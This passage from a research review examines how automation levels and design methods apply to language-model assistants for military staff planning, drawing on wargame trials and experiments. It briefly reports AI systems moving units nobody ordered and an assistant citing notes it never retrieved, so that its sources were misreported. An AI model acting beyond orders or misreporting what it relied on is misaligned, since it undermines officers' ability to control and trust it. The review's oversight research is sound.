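Evidence from other working environments doesn't resolve the dispute. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe et al. studied rail signalling, a complex control environment. Workload fell as the level of automation rose, during both disruption and normal running, and performance varied least between people at the highest level. These results support the benefit side of the trade-off, with no sign that workload rebounds when conditions get difficult. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) describe earlier studies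 of a single level, partial automation, as mixed. Some found workload about the same as in manual driving, and others found it unsuitable. If one level can affect drivers so differently, the level alone cannot determine the effect.

### What a designer can still infer

The ten-level scale does poorly on the fourth classification test, predicting human performance. In the battlefield experiment, levels 2, 3 and 4 differed in how much they helped but not in whether wrong advice did damage. Most staff assistants that only produce text fall in that range.

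The four-stage model predicts human performance better, mainly because of one comparison. People are more vulnerable to wrong advice when a machine recommends a choice than when it describes the situation and leaves the choice to them. Three teams found this in different tasks, and one of the teams tested professional pilots. The pilots also performed worse when the status display was wrong, so limiting the machine to analysis reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

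Predictions about workload and situation awareness are much weaker. The average effects are in the expected direction, but individual experiments contradict them too often for a designer to rely on the stage profile alone. Complacency seems to depend at least as much on the person's other tasks as on the stage profile. The experiments provide almost no evidence about skill loss, because a student who learned a task that morning has no long-practised skill to lose. A brigade therefore cannot use degree of automation to predict whether its plans officers will still be able to write an order by hand after a year with an assistant.

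A designer can't get g and l from the meta-analysis either, because it recorded only the order of results, not their size. If language models affect people as the older aids did, officers using the crossing-site assistant will be more likely to follow a wrong sentence 4 than to go wrong with a plain list of facts about each site. Finding out how much more likely, and so how reliable the assistant would have to be, would take an experiment that gives officers right and wrong answers in known proportions and measures what they decide.

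## What trials with language-model assistants show about those predictions

The staff trials published in 2025 and 2026 did not have that design, and the laboratory experiments that come closest used other tasks. Pak and colleagues also question whether effects found only in trained operators working in bounded domains apply to generative AI at all, since it gives finished work to untrained users, on any subject, across a whole population. They leave open whether the effects persist, intensify or change form when none of the earlier conditions holds.

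### Which of the old conditions a staff officer meets

Most participants in the classic experiments were students who had practised one task with one machine, so calling them "trained operators" overstates their training.

A staff officer has nearly the opposite training, with years of practice in military work but often very little with the assistant. The domain is partly bounded. Doctrine and the scenario limit what a warning order can contain, but the officer can also ask the assistant about soil mechanics or the law of armed conflict, and nothing on the screen shows where its answers become unreliable. The officer receives finished work, as in the crossing-site answer. A brigade staff is small, but GenAI.mil is open to millions of people.

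Professional training seems to give some protection against wrong advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared West Point cadets with the general public on identification tasks. The cadets were significantly less likely to follow an AI system's wrong advice on easy items. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with people recruited online on decisions about tutoring. When the AI suggested a wrong label with no explanation, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the online participants 75.5%. When the AI added written reasoning, the two groups no longer differed significantly. This is worrying for staffs, whose assistants nearly always give reasons, though one non-significant comparison can't show that the tutors' advantage had disappeared.

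### Fourteen students against two

The most direct comparison of a staff with and without an assistant comes from the US Army's Command and General Staff College, which educates mid-career officers. *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, April 2026) describes how 14 students did a mission analysis by the usual methods, with minimal AI support. Two other students built four language-model agents on Vantage, an Army data platform, and used them to produce a parallel briefing.

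| Agent | What it received | What it produced | Closest stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | all scenario documents, doctrine, commander's guidance | estimates for each staff function, tasks, constraints, assumptions, risks | acquisition and analysis |
| Intelligence | base order, intelligence annex, doctrine | enemy situation, key terrain, collection plan | analysis |
| Combined | the products of the overall and intelligence agents | timeline, problem and mission statements, criteria for judging courses of action | analysis, with some influence on decision selection |
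| Briefing | the other agents' products only | the text of the slides | drafting, which has no stage of its own |

The 14 students took about 5 hours, and the pair took 2, including an hour setting up the agents. That is roughly 70 person-hours for the students and 4 for the pair, but in that time all 14 students also read the order and argued about it. The prediction about situation awareness concerns what each team knew at the end, which the trial did not measure.

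The agents' briefing reached "60% equivalence" to the human one, or 90% without the slides that depended on maps and diagrams, which the agents could describe but not draw. The intelligence portion scored 30% with its missing graphics counted. The score measures resemblance to the human products, with full marks for an exact match. If the agents had noticed a danger that all 14 students missed, the briefing would have matched less well. According to the article, the agents' problem and mission statements were clearer than the students', but this kind of scale can't record that advantage.

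The briefing agent, at the end of the chain, did not receive the original documents, so if the intelligence agent had dropped a report like the patrol's, the briefing agent could not have put it back. Something similar did happen with risk assessments, which were missing from the final briefing because of gaps in the agents' instructions. Here a human briefing was available for comparison, but a staff with only the agents' version would have found the omission harder to notice.

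This was a single run, and the article reports neither blind scoring nor planted errors. The run also stopped before the course-of-action stage, so it can't show whether recommending a choice is riskier than analysing one. The agents used models of the GPT-4.1 class, and newer models are better, so the 60% is probably a low estimate of what a pair of officers could produce now. The run does support the benefit side of the trade-off, because automating the early stages saved a great deal of time on text.

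### Where officers use an assistant

The laboratory experiments assigned people to a form of automation. Officers can choose when to use an assistant, and their choices affect the risk.

During the 2024–2025 academic year, the Marine Corps Command and Staff College gave a few students a language-model tool in four of its five planning exercises. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) describes the trial using surveys and the vendor's usage data. Students used the tool mostly in mission analysis and less in later steps, when they tended to ask one another instead. Those who kept using it reported better answers, but they were self-selected and judged their own results. Many of the others had little experience with such tools and gave up in frustration.

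Students were also more willing to use it outside their own field. An Army artillery officer was much keener to consult it when his role in the exercise was sustainment or information planner. In the last and largest exercise, where more students worked in their own specialities, they often found its answers redundant.

This is sensible, since an expert has less to learn from a general answer. But it means officers turn to the assistant when they are least able to see that it is wrong. In the break-even formula, both the gain from a right answer and the loss from a wrong one are larger. This pattern also weakens the claim that officers meet the condition of professional training, because the artillery officer planning logistics is nearly a novice at the task.

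### What happened in the wargames

After mission analysis, a staff tests its courses of action by playing them out in turns, each with a friendly action, an enemy reaction and a counteraction. Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* (2026) reports that on 12 November 2025 two groups of 16 students completed a combined nine turns in under three hours, with an AI agent working out the results. Parallel teams without AI completed one or two turns. On the sixth turn, the agent identified a fuel shortage that the students planning supply had not noticed.

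The students also corrected the agent repeatedly. They raised enemy lethality when it underestimated the density of missile salvos, and stopped it from moving supply units that nobody had ordered to move. These officers had just taken a two-hour class on writing prompts and overriding the model, and they had probability tables to check it against. Nobody planted errors and counted how many got through, either in this case or with the section chiefs at Fort Polk, so it is unknown how many errors either group missed.

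Staff who challenge a model's result can't always establish whether it is right. *Accelerating Decision-Making*, in Small Wars Journal, describes another game at the same college, in which three friendly companies attacked more than five enemy ones. The model left the friendly force at 75% strength and the enemy at 40%. The staff thought this too optimistic and asked for the reasoning, which relied on air and artillery support being fully effective. When they reran the turn with weaker support, the friendly force ended at 55% to 70% strength. The article concludes that the model's logic was sound and that the staff had wrongly assumed the support would be marginal. The reruns show that the result depended on air and artillery support, but they can't show that 75% was realistic, because the same model produced every figure.

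The clearest case of a bad recommendation comes from the Army War College. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a game on 18 July 2025 in which a team asked Donovan, a system running GPT-4o on a classified network, for a solution. The first recommendation looked valid but ignored resource limits. The team saw the flaw thirty minutes into play, and one member still deferred to the system, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf write that the team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

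They call their evidence anecdotal, and their other example is more mixed. In a crisis exercise on 1 July, students finished with a policy much less aggressive than the system's first proposal, so they had not become anchored to it. Neither the students nor the system mentioned Taiwan, which the facilitator thought they should have considered. When a person and a system miss the same thing, the omission is harder to catch than a bad recommendation, because neither one's work gives a reason to look for it.

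Help limited to analysis can leave more room for disagreement. *Designing AI Integration* (Noll and McConnell, 2026) describes a student group that used Claude to judge which of five plans the enemy was following as 40 pieces of news arrived. Claude gave the enemy's bridging equipment less weight than the students did. They let Claude keep its own assessment and used that as a contrary view. There was no comparison group, and the article doesn't say which plan the enemy was following, so the disagreement shows independence rather than accuracy.

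Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports the much-quoted result that 97% of the courses of action from the best of six tools were viable and tactically valid, against 48% of those from human participants. The humans were working outside their normal training and under deliberate time pressure, and the winning company had reformatted all the data for its tool beforehand. Even at face value, the 97% describes the tool's output and doesn't show what an officer does with the other 3%. It is close to the r of the break-even formula, though a valid course of action need not be the best one.

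### Experiments in which the model is wrong

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports the best test with a language model of whether wrong recommendations do more damage than wrong information. People recruited online judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were factually accurate. A second model searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. Different groups saw different parts of its output.

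Ten groups took part, averaging 72 people each. The main analysis covers 280 hard sentences on which the model had low confidence and was right only 60.5% of the time. The table gives the raters' accuracy where the article reports it, and otherwise the change in accuracy compared with working without help.

| What raters saw | Model's verdict right | Model's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
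| Search results | no significant change | no significant change |
| Search results and selected evidence | 79.3% | 64.0%, no significant change |
| Evidence and reasoning, no verdict | better | no significant change |
| Verdict alone | better | no significant change |
| Verdict and confidence | better | worse |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | worse |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | worse |
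| Two full outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | no significant change | no significant change |

Search results and evidence correspond to information acquisition, reasoning to information analysis, and the verdict to decision selection. On this mapping, the results fit the four-stage model fairly well. The fullest help gave the largest benefit when the model was right and did significant harm when it was wrong. Groups that saw no verdict suffered no significant harm. The harm from the verdict alone fell just short of significance, so the results don't establish that a bare verdict is safe or that the danger comes only from the reasoning or confidence score shown with it.

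The verdict's effect can be estimated roughly from overall accuracy, which was 69.3% without help and did not improve significantly with the full output. If the full output left accuracy at exactly 69.3%, raters must have been right on about 44% of the sentences where the model was wrong, since they were right on 86% of those where it was right. Accuracy with the full output would then be 7 points higher than with evidence alone when the model is right and 20 points lower when it is wrong, so the full output is better only if the model is right more than about 75% of the time. On these sentences it was right much less often. Over the whole set of 1,918 sentences it was right 87.7% of the time, which would favour showing the verdict if the gains and losses were the same on easier sentences.

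In a later round, after practice, raters from the same pool were 82.7% accurate without help, up from 75.1%. Evidence no longer made a significant difference on the hard sentences, and the output with a verdict and confidence made raters less accurate than those working alone. People who are good at a task therefore may not get the benefit that novices do, but can still be misled.

This experiment does not show that officers who receive a selection of passages will notice that a crucial one is missing. Jain and colleagues counted a case as wrong when the final verdict was wrong, and they acknowledge that the evidence might still have been sound. Raters who saw only evidence may have done well on those cases because the evidence was good. In the crossing-site answer, the fault is in the evidence itself, which omits the patrol report.

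Other studies support the distinction between evidence and verdicts. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) had people check AI-generated answers using the full source document, passages that a search tool had retrieved from it, or a model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer. People worked faster with retrieved passages than with the full document, and the quality of their checking was comparable. They were also fast with explanations, but relied on them too much and became less accurate, particularly when the answers were long. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), a preregistered experiment with 308 people, adding sources to a model's answers made people less likely to accept wrong answers and more likely to accept right ones, though explanations were more effective at increasing acceptance of right answers.

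The effect of adding reasoning to a recommendation is less settled. In *AI Knows Best?*, written reasoning significantly increased how often people were wrong along with the AI, while highlighting the relevant text did not. But in *From Text to Trust* (2025), people predicted incomes and reoffending with a recommendation from an AI model. Adding a language model's analysis changed neither their accuracy nor their reliance, whether the analysis appeared all at once or in sequence.

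Offering people two answers instead of one apparently did no harm when the model was wrong, which the older work would not have predicted. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) gave some people a model's top two answers and let others delegate parts of the problem without seeing the model's answer to the whole. Seeing two answers raised accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the second figure had a margin from −2.2 to +12.7. Delegating parts made no significant difference in either case. The list of two may have avoided the harm done by the list of three options in the battlefield experiment because the second answer was sometimes right. The researchers interpreted the uneven gain as a sign of overreliance, but failing to benefit from a wrong answer is less harmful than being misled by it.

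### From writing to checking

These experiments gave people short answers to check, but an assistant that drafts documents changes the job more. In *Ironies of Generative AI*, Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2024) describe this change as a shift from production to evaluation. The user judges text or code that the system has written, and knows less about the context than an author would. They compare this with the earlier shift in aviation and industry from controlling machines to monitoring them, which often replaced one kind of work with another instead of reducing the amount of work.

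The evidence comes mainly from programming. In one comparison, people using GitHub Copilot, which proposes whole stretches of code, were less likely to finish their tasks than people using ordinary autocomplete, and those who finished were no faster. Programmers said they could not spot errors in generated code as they would have in their own. When they had many suggestions to check, some looked for familiar keywords and structures. An officer might similarly check that a draft order has all its paragraphs and the right unit names. That would catch some of the Fort Polk errors but would miss a plausible travel time that is an hour off.

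These studies used tools from 2022 and 2023, and current models write far better code. Better output contains fewer errors to find, but it doesn't give the user an author's knowledge of the text. There may also be more of it to check. In a staff exercise reported in Small Wars Journal, intelligence and executive summaries that had rarely exceeded three pages averaged 20 once a model helped write them. In the wargame of November 2025, the agent returned 800 to 1,200 words each turn, and the officers validated them in huddles of 60 to 90 seconds. One person would have to read more than 500 words a minute to finish the text in that time. The staff sections may have divided it up, in which case each checked only a part.

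In War on the Rocks, a planner at U.S. Forces Japan who worked with language models over a long period writes that a complete answer is tempting to accept, but that a campaign plan usually fails because nobody set priorities among aims that could not all be met. Checking each statement in a 20-page summary would not reveal that omission.

Neither taxonomy accounts for how much text the assistant produces. A three-page summary and a 20-page one can have the same stage profile and the same level, though the longer one gives the officer several times as much to check.

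Keeping people involved in more steps also has drawbacks. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used agents for six everyday tasks in a simulation, such as booking flights and paying credit card bills. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step, and the researchers varied how much people took part in each stage. Involvement helped people repair imperfect plans and fix errors in execution, but in some tasks it made the plan worse. It also imposed a high mental load and lowered people's confidence in their decisions. It did not help them learn when to trust the agent, apparently because a wrong plan could look as plausible as a right one. An officer approving the seven-step plan for coordinating the crossing would face the same problem.

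### How the predictions stand

The table sets the predictions from the older research against the evidence with language models.

| Prediction | Standing | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| More help brings more benefit when the machine is right | mostly supported | the fullest outputs helped most in the fact-checking experiment of Jain and colleagues |
| Wrong recommendations do more harm than help limited to evidence | supported outside staff work | the same experiment, with similar results in *To Believe or Not To Believe* |
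| A short list of options leaves people open to wrong advice | contradicted once | no loss with two answers in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* |
| More automation lowers workload | mixed | involvement was tiring for the participants of He and colleagues, but checking generated work is also demanding |
| More automation lowers situation awareness | suggestive reports only | programmers in the studies that Simkute and colleagues review struggled to understand generated code |
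| People check less when other tasks compete for attention | untested on staffs | no staff trial compared light and heavy workloads |
| People recover worse after a breakdown | untested on staffs | no staff trial switched the assistant off partway through |
| Skills decline with disuse | untested on staffs | no staff trial followed officers for long enough |

On the fourth classification test, the four-stage model again does better than the ten-level scale because it separates supplying evidence from giving a verdict. But its support comes from trials in which people checked single facts. An officer choosing a crossing site must combine dozens of reports and weigh risks, and may have to debate the answer with a group.

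### The missing experiment

A suitable experiment would give trained officers a series of problems like the crossing-site request, each with a few dozen reports. Five groups would get different amounts of help: none, selected passages from the reports, passages plus an assessment, those two plus a recommended site, and all three plus a draft order. Everyone would have the full reports, so they could always check the help they were given. Independent officers would agree on the right choice beforehand and score the resulting orders without knowing which group had written them.

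Each officer would solve ten problems, and the assistant would be wrong in two. The experimenters would have to plant each error at a known stage and carry it through every later stage. In one problem, the passages would omit a decisive report, so the assessment, recommendation and order would omit it too. In the other, the passages would be complete, but the assessment would draw a wrong conclusion from them. The problem with the missing report would show whether giving officers only the passages is still safe when the selection is faulty, which the fact-checking experiments leave open.

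The same sessions could also test whether officers check less when they are busy, by requiring them to answer radio messages during half of the problems. Hiding the screen and asking officers where the enemy reserve is would test their situation awareness. An eleventh problem with the assistant switched off would test recovery.

The number of officers is the main obstacle. Suppose one group chooses correctly in 60% of the cases where the assistant is wrong and another in only 40%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% level of significance, each group must make about

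(1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6))² / 0.2² ≈ 97

decisions with a wrong assistant. At two per officer, that is 49 officers in each group and 245 altogether. The true number is somewhat higher, because an officer who misses one planted error is more likely to miss the other. Skill loss would need a separate study, in which officers write an order by hand before they first use an assistant and again a year later, alongside colleagues who have worked without one.

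## Design methods that replace or extend levels

Such an experiment would show which of five finished forms of help officers use best, but a designer must first decide what the screen shows, when the assistant stops to ask, and what the officer can change. Critics have argued for more than a decade that levels help little with these decisions, even if they classify the finished design well.

### The Defense Science Board's objection

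The best-known official criticism of levels is the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). The board is an independent committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, and its task force on autonomy dealt mainly with uncrewed vehicles. The task force reviewed many of the studies of levels that the Department of Defense had funded, called them "counter-productive" and recommended that the department abandon levels.

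The task force objected mainly that levels draw attention to the computer rather than to its collaboration with the operator. Military programmes had turned levels into roadmaps whose milestones were computer functions. The task force thought this led to brittle designs, with gaps that extra people had to fill. Levels also implied that a vehicle could stay at one level for a whole mission, although it runs several functions at once and may need a person for only some of them.

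This criticism is mostly about how people used the levels. The task force described Sheridan's taxonomy as a vocabulary for the state of interaction at a given moment. Canellas and Haga (2020) report that Sheridan said in 2018 that levels were never intended as "a prescription for designing automation". His claim is easier to accept for the 1978 list than for the four-stage model, because the 2000 paper he co-wrote on that model includes a procedure for choosing levels.

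The Defense Science Board proposed replacing levels with an examination of each design from three views. The first considers users at each echelon, from the vehicle operator to the mission commander. The second follows the division of work through the phases of a mission. The third covers five trade-offs, such as efficiency against thoroughness, where the danger is getting locked into a wrong plan. The crossing-site assistant creates this danger when it saves the staff from reading 46 reports and then drafts an order for a site with a soft bank. The framework would prompt a designer to consider that trade-off, but it doesn't provide a way to resolve it.

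The task force based its conclusion on briefings and a review of programmes, and did not compare designs made with and without levels. The conclusion still had some influence. Bornstein (2015), in *DoD Autonomy Roadmap*, used the three-view framework as the starting point for the department's plans. Levels nevertheless remained in use, and researchers have since devised new ones for language-model agents.

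### Interdependence analysis

In 2011, Johnson and colleagues similarly objected that the usual approaches to human-machine cooperation relied on levels to judge the machine and divide up the tasks. A level describes what the machine does but leaves out what the person must see, know and do, especially since the 2000 list dropped the human column of the 1978 table. Levels are also available only late in the design process, because a coder can't rate an assistant until somebody has specified it. If two assistants are both rated level 4, designers can't use the rating to choose between them.

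Function allocation, which means designing a system by deciding which tasks go to the person and which to the machine, has a similar gap. It settles who does each task but not how the two coordinate. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, therefore start from the ways in which people and machines rely on each other. Their main tool, interdependence analysis, is a table that the designer fills in and then uses to derive requirements:

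1. Break the task into subtasks and list the capacities each one needs. A capacity can be knowledge, a skill, an ability or a resource such as time.
2. List the possible teams. One party performs the subtask and the others may support it. Then swap the roles.
3. Rate the performer. Green means it can do the work, yellow that it is less than fully reliable, orange that it has some capacity but not enough, and red that it has none.
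4. Rate each supporter. Red means it cannot help, orange that its help is necessary, yellow that its help would improve reliability, and green that its help would improve efficiency.
5. Use the colours to choose which relationships to support, and work out what each party must be able to observe, predict and direct.
6. Choose mechanisms that meet those requirements, and check whether they disturb any other relationship in the table.

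*Observability* means each party can see the relevant parts of the other's status and knowledge. *Predictability* means each party's actions are regular enough for the other to rely on when planning its own. *Directability* means each party can influence what the other does, by command, suggestion or warning.

In one example, a robot can steer around obstacles but can't always tell whether it could drive through one. A remote operator could help, but only if the operator can see the obstacle (observability), the robot reliably asks before it goes on (predictability), and the answer changes what the robot does (directability).

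Johnson and colleagues used the method in a 2013 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which 26 teams operated a simulated humanoid robot. One task was to pick up a hose and attach it to a spigot. Johnson's team first automated the grasp with a fixed script, which kept failing because the robot couldn't check its own grasp and the operator had no chance to. The team then let the operator preview each step, and later also change, repeat or skip it. In the contest's five hose runs, half of the 50 scripts ran without intervention. Eight failed, and the team recovered each time.

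An officer who clicks once to approve the seven-step plan for coordinating the crossing is in much the same position as the operator with the fixed script. The contest suggests a middle option between approving the whole plan once and approving every step, in which the officer can see and change the next step but doesn't have to respond each time. This works only if the program leaves the officer enough time to intervene, and some steps, such as sending an order, are hard to repeat or undo.

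The team won the contest with 52 points, against 39 for the runner-up. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much of the win was due to the method rather than the team's skill. Johnson and colleagues concede that a creative designer could have come up with the same features without the method.

### What the analysis specifies for the far bank

The table applies the method to one part of the crossing-site request, finding out whether the far bank at each site will bear heavy vehicles. It shows only one of the possible teams, and its ratings are rough judgements about the constructed assistant.

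| Capacity needed | Assistant as performer | Officer as supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Find every report about the ground | yellow: may leave one out | yellow: can check what it found |
| Interpret those reports | yellow: may misread one | yellow: can correct it |
| Know the vehicles' weights and loads | orange: has general figures but not tomorrow's loads | orange: can get them from the engineer company |
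| Learn the state of the bank now | red: cannot look | orange: can ask for a new patrol |

Three requirements follow:

- The officer must be able to see, for every report, whether it mentions the ground at either site, along with the passage and its time. If no report covers a site, the display must show that too.
- The officer must be able to count on the assistant to raise doubts about the bank before it recommends a site. For example, the program could withhold the recommendation until each site has a ground report from the last 12 hours or the officer waives the check.
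- The officer must be able to add a new patrol report or rule out a site, and have the assessment, the recommendation and the draft order all change to match.

The redesign leaves the recommendation at level 4 and the stage profile at about (3, 2, 2, 0). But it would give the officer a good chance of seeing the patrol's report of a soft bank, and a programmer could start work from the three requirements.

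The display needs some care, because a language model generates its list of sources as it does the rest of its text. *The Interface Is Downstream* (Ouilhet Olmos, 2026) describes a personal assistant that cited two notes it had not retrieved. It had retrieved a summary it wrote earlier, which credited those notes, but did not cite the summary. A reviewer examined 33 of the assistant's citations and judged that in 16 of them an uncited document of this kind had supplied the claim. The study shows that a link to a real document is weak evidence of what an answer relied on, but it can't show how common the fault is, because it is one builder's study of his own system.

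A safer design for the far bank would run the model separately on each of the 46 reports and have the program display all 46 results, each in its own row. The model might still misread the patrol's report, but the officer could open that report's row.

The analysis can also miss things. A designer who listed only the river's width and the enemy's position as things to find out would overlook the bank, just as the assistant did. The remedy also creates work, since somebody has to read the rows. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a guide dog, which helps a blind person get around but needs that person to direct it. They warn that too much information can be as big a problem as too little.

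### Control and automation as separate dimensions

Shneiderman's proposal to give automation and control separate axes is simpler. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* draws them as a chart, on which automation increases to the right and human control increases upwards. One of its examples is pain relief after surgery:

- *Low automation, low control:* a drip delivers a fixed dose.
- *High automation, low control:* a machine chooses the dose from sensor readings.
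- *Low automation, high control:* the patient squeezes a trigger for a dose, and a lockout prevents overdoses.
- *High automation, high control:* the patient squeezes the trigger, and the machine uses sensors and data about the patient to choose a safe dose and explains the limits.

The last of these is usually, but not always, the goal. An airbag has to act before anyone could intervene, and people who play the piano want to do it themselves. Shneiderman also marks danger zones at the far ends of both axes. He cites the Boeing 737 MAX as a case of excessive automation, because its flight-control software depended on one sensor and the pilots' manual did not mention the software. Excessive human control lets people make mistakes that a simple interlock would prevent. In a brigade, an interlock might stop an officer from sending an order that names a nonexistent unit.

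The crossing-site assistant belongs on the right of the chart because it automates most of the reading and drafting. Its vertical position is harder to settle, because the officer has full control over whether the order goes out but almost none over which reports shape the answer. A coder could defend placing it near the top for the order or near the bottom for the evidence. Adding the display of ground reports would raise the position for the evidence without moving it to the left.

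The control axis of Shneiderman's chart puts several kinds of control on one line, a fault it shares with the ten-level scale. Shneiderman acknowledges that both axes still need objective measures. The chart is useful for challenging the assumption that more automation must mean less control, but finding out which kind of control is missing requires something like interdependence analysis.

Shneiderman rejects the idea of computers as teammates or "co-active partners", and names Johnson and colleagues as proponents. The disagreement matters less to a designer than it seems, because Shneiderman's requirements that systems be comprehensible, predictable and controllable are close to observable, predictable and directable. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) notes that researchers still dispute whether meeting those requirements makes an AI system a teammate. It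 also cites a finding that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, so a design that supports cooperation may still perform badly.

### A different level for each step

In *Designing by Degree*, van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2026) at TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied scientific research, kept levels and tried to make them more useful. They started from an eight-level NASA scale that divides work into observing, orienting (interpreting what one has observed), deciding and acting. This sequence, known as the OODA loop, is a common model of military decisions. They named each level and stated whether the person is in the loop (taking part), on the loop (supervising, with a chance to intervene) or out of it.

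| Level | Name | The person's part | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human | does everything | is the loop |
| 2 | Operated | does every step, with automation as a tool | in |
| 3 | Informed | creates and assigns tasks for the system to execute | in |
| 4 | Task delegation | selects from proposed tasks before time runs out | in |
| 5 | Play delegation | sets goals and limits, and can veto a ready-made plan in time | on |
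| 6 | Goal delegation | sets goals, and can intervene once execution has begun | on |
| 7 | Mission delegation with veto | sets the mission, hears only what the situation requires, and can override late | on |
| 8 | Mission delegation | sets the mission and has no further contact | out |

The convoy tool that books a route if nobody chooses in time fell between two levels of the ten-level scale, but it fits level 4 of this framework. The framework counts the person at level 4 as in the loop, which can mislead, because the system carries out its own proposal if the time runs out. One of the published patterns even uses the label "human-approved execution" for an action that can start when a visible countdown ends. A brigade that adopted this wording could send out an order the officer never approved, if the officer was out of the room when the countdown ended.

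Van Tuijn and colleagues tested the framework on the case of a fleet of uncrewed naval boats doing surveillance. They built one interface for level 4 and another for level 6, and two naval operations experts tried both in a scenario that went from low urgency to an acute threat. Neither level was clearly better throughout. They then wrote a mixed design as a *team design pattern*, a reusable template that sets out who does what, what the people and the system each need, and the expected advantages and drawbacks.

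In the mixed pattern, the system gathers and filters information at level 6, with details available on demand. It also interprets the situation at level 6 and gives its reasons, but the operator can open an unfiltered view. For decisions, it ranks possible actions, as at level 4, and the operator can add others. It carries out routine manoeuvres by itself and uses the level 4 procedure for critical actions. Two more experts evaluated an interface for this pattern and also preferred different levels for different steps.

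These preferences come from four people, who did not have to catch planted errors. Van Tuijn and colleagues say the mixed pattern's claimed advantages still need a full evaluation. They also warn of *mode confusion*, in which operators misunderstand who is in control because the system acts by itself in some cases and waits in others. Their partial remedy is to lock critical tasks before the mission so that nobody can switch them to automatic execution. A staff could lock the sending of orders in the same way.

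They also warn that high automation in the early steps can make operators rely too much on the system later. The error in the crossing-site answer is in those early steps. The full reports would be available on demand, but an officer who trusts the summary has little reason to open them.

### The case for keeping levels

The best argument for keeping levels is that they could serve as a shared language for designers, engineers, command staff and policy-makers, as Van Tuijn and colleagues want. "Level 5 for sending orders" fits on one line of a brigade's procedures, and a commander can remember it. An interdependence table for a whole river crossing would run to several pages, and few people outside the design team would read it.

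People need to use the same language, but "level 4" already means different things on the ten-level and TNO scales. Descriptive names reduce the confusion only if everyone knows their definitions.

Levels can also work alongside the other methods. Endsley's talk slides, *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, present the level (how much to automate) as one of several design choices, along with which function to automate and when. A designer could use interdependence analysis to specify the assistant and then assign a level to each consequential action, so that the approving authority has something short to check. This use doesn't depend on the disputed claim that levels predict human performance.

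### Costs and tests

Interdependence analysis takes the most work. If each of *n* parties takes a turn as performer, every capacity needs *n*² ratings. With an officer, an assistant and an engineer, a request that needs 20 capacities requires 20 × 3² = 180 ratings. At five minutes each, that is 15 hours, not counting the time to choose and build a mechanism. A new model may change many of the ratings. The specialists at US Transportation Command could hardly have done this for every app they built, but could have done it for the few whose errors would matter most.

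| Method | Main cost | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Three views of the Defense Science Board | a review across users, phases and trade-offs | a panel's judgement |
| Interdependence analysis | many ratings, which need revising as the system changes | one team's win in a robot contest |
| Control and automation chart | a few minutes, but with no agreed measures | illustrative examples |
| TNO levels and patterns | interfaces to build, experts to consult and operators to train | four experts' evaluations |

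None of the four methods appears to have been tested on a language-model assistant in a controlled study, although several recent papers recommend the ideas behind interdependence analysis. *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems* (2025) proposes coactive design for AI agents but describes implementing it as a complex challenge. *Shared Understanding in Human-AI Teams* (2026) extends the approach to work that passes between several people and agents over time, where a stored summary may become inaccurate as circumstances change. On a staff, this could happen when the night shift hands a conversation with the assistant to the day shift.

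*Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (2026) argues that older guidelines still apply because they reflect the relationship between person and agent rather than the agent's architecture. It suggests assessing shared control by checking whether users can inspect, interrupt, override or redirect the agent's actions. The argument is convincing for observability, since an officer needs to know about the soft bank no matter what kind of machine reads the reports. Predictability is just as necessary but harder to achieve, because a language model's answer can change with the wording of the request or by chance.

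The experiment with five groups of officers could test the method if it had a sixth group. This group would get the fifth group's recommendation and draft order, plus the display of each report's information about the ground. Both groups' assistants would be at level 4, so if the sixth group rejected the northern site more often, the difference would come from something the level doesn't describe.

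## Which levels-based design rules still hold

Until someone runs that experiment, designers have to rely on rules from older research. Most come from the 2000 paper by Parasuraman and colleagues or from the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a committee report on AI in US military command and control. The committee knew of the Defense Science Board's criticism of levels but sided with Kaber and Endsley, who argue that levels are central to decisions every automation designer has to make.

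Each rule depends on a condition that cockpits and control rooms usually met. Staff assistants often don't meet it, though in several cases they would with a different interface.

### Automate information stages more than decisions

The committee concluded that AI is most useful when it helps people understand a situation, particularly by combining large and varied sets of data. This use is also the least likely to leave people out of the loop, meaning they lose track of a task the machine is doing. AI that completes a whole function, from gathering data to acting on it, carries the greatest risk. In the experiments on wrong advice, recommendations misled people more than information did, which supports the rule.

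The rule depends on an information aid leaving the underlying data in view. The crossing-site assistant replaces 46 reports with three sentences, which omit the patrol's report of a soft bank. This omission occurs at the stage where the rule favors automation. The rule still holds if the interface keeps the reports visible.

### Keep high-risk decisions at a moderate level

Parasuraman and colleagues recommended low to moderate automation of decisions and actions when the stakes are high, as Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2024) recount in *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode*. Parasuraman's group feared that a person who had been out of the loop would do badly when they had to take over from a failed machine.

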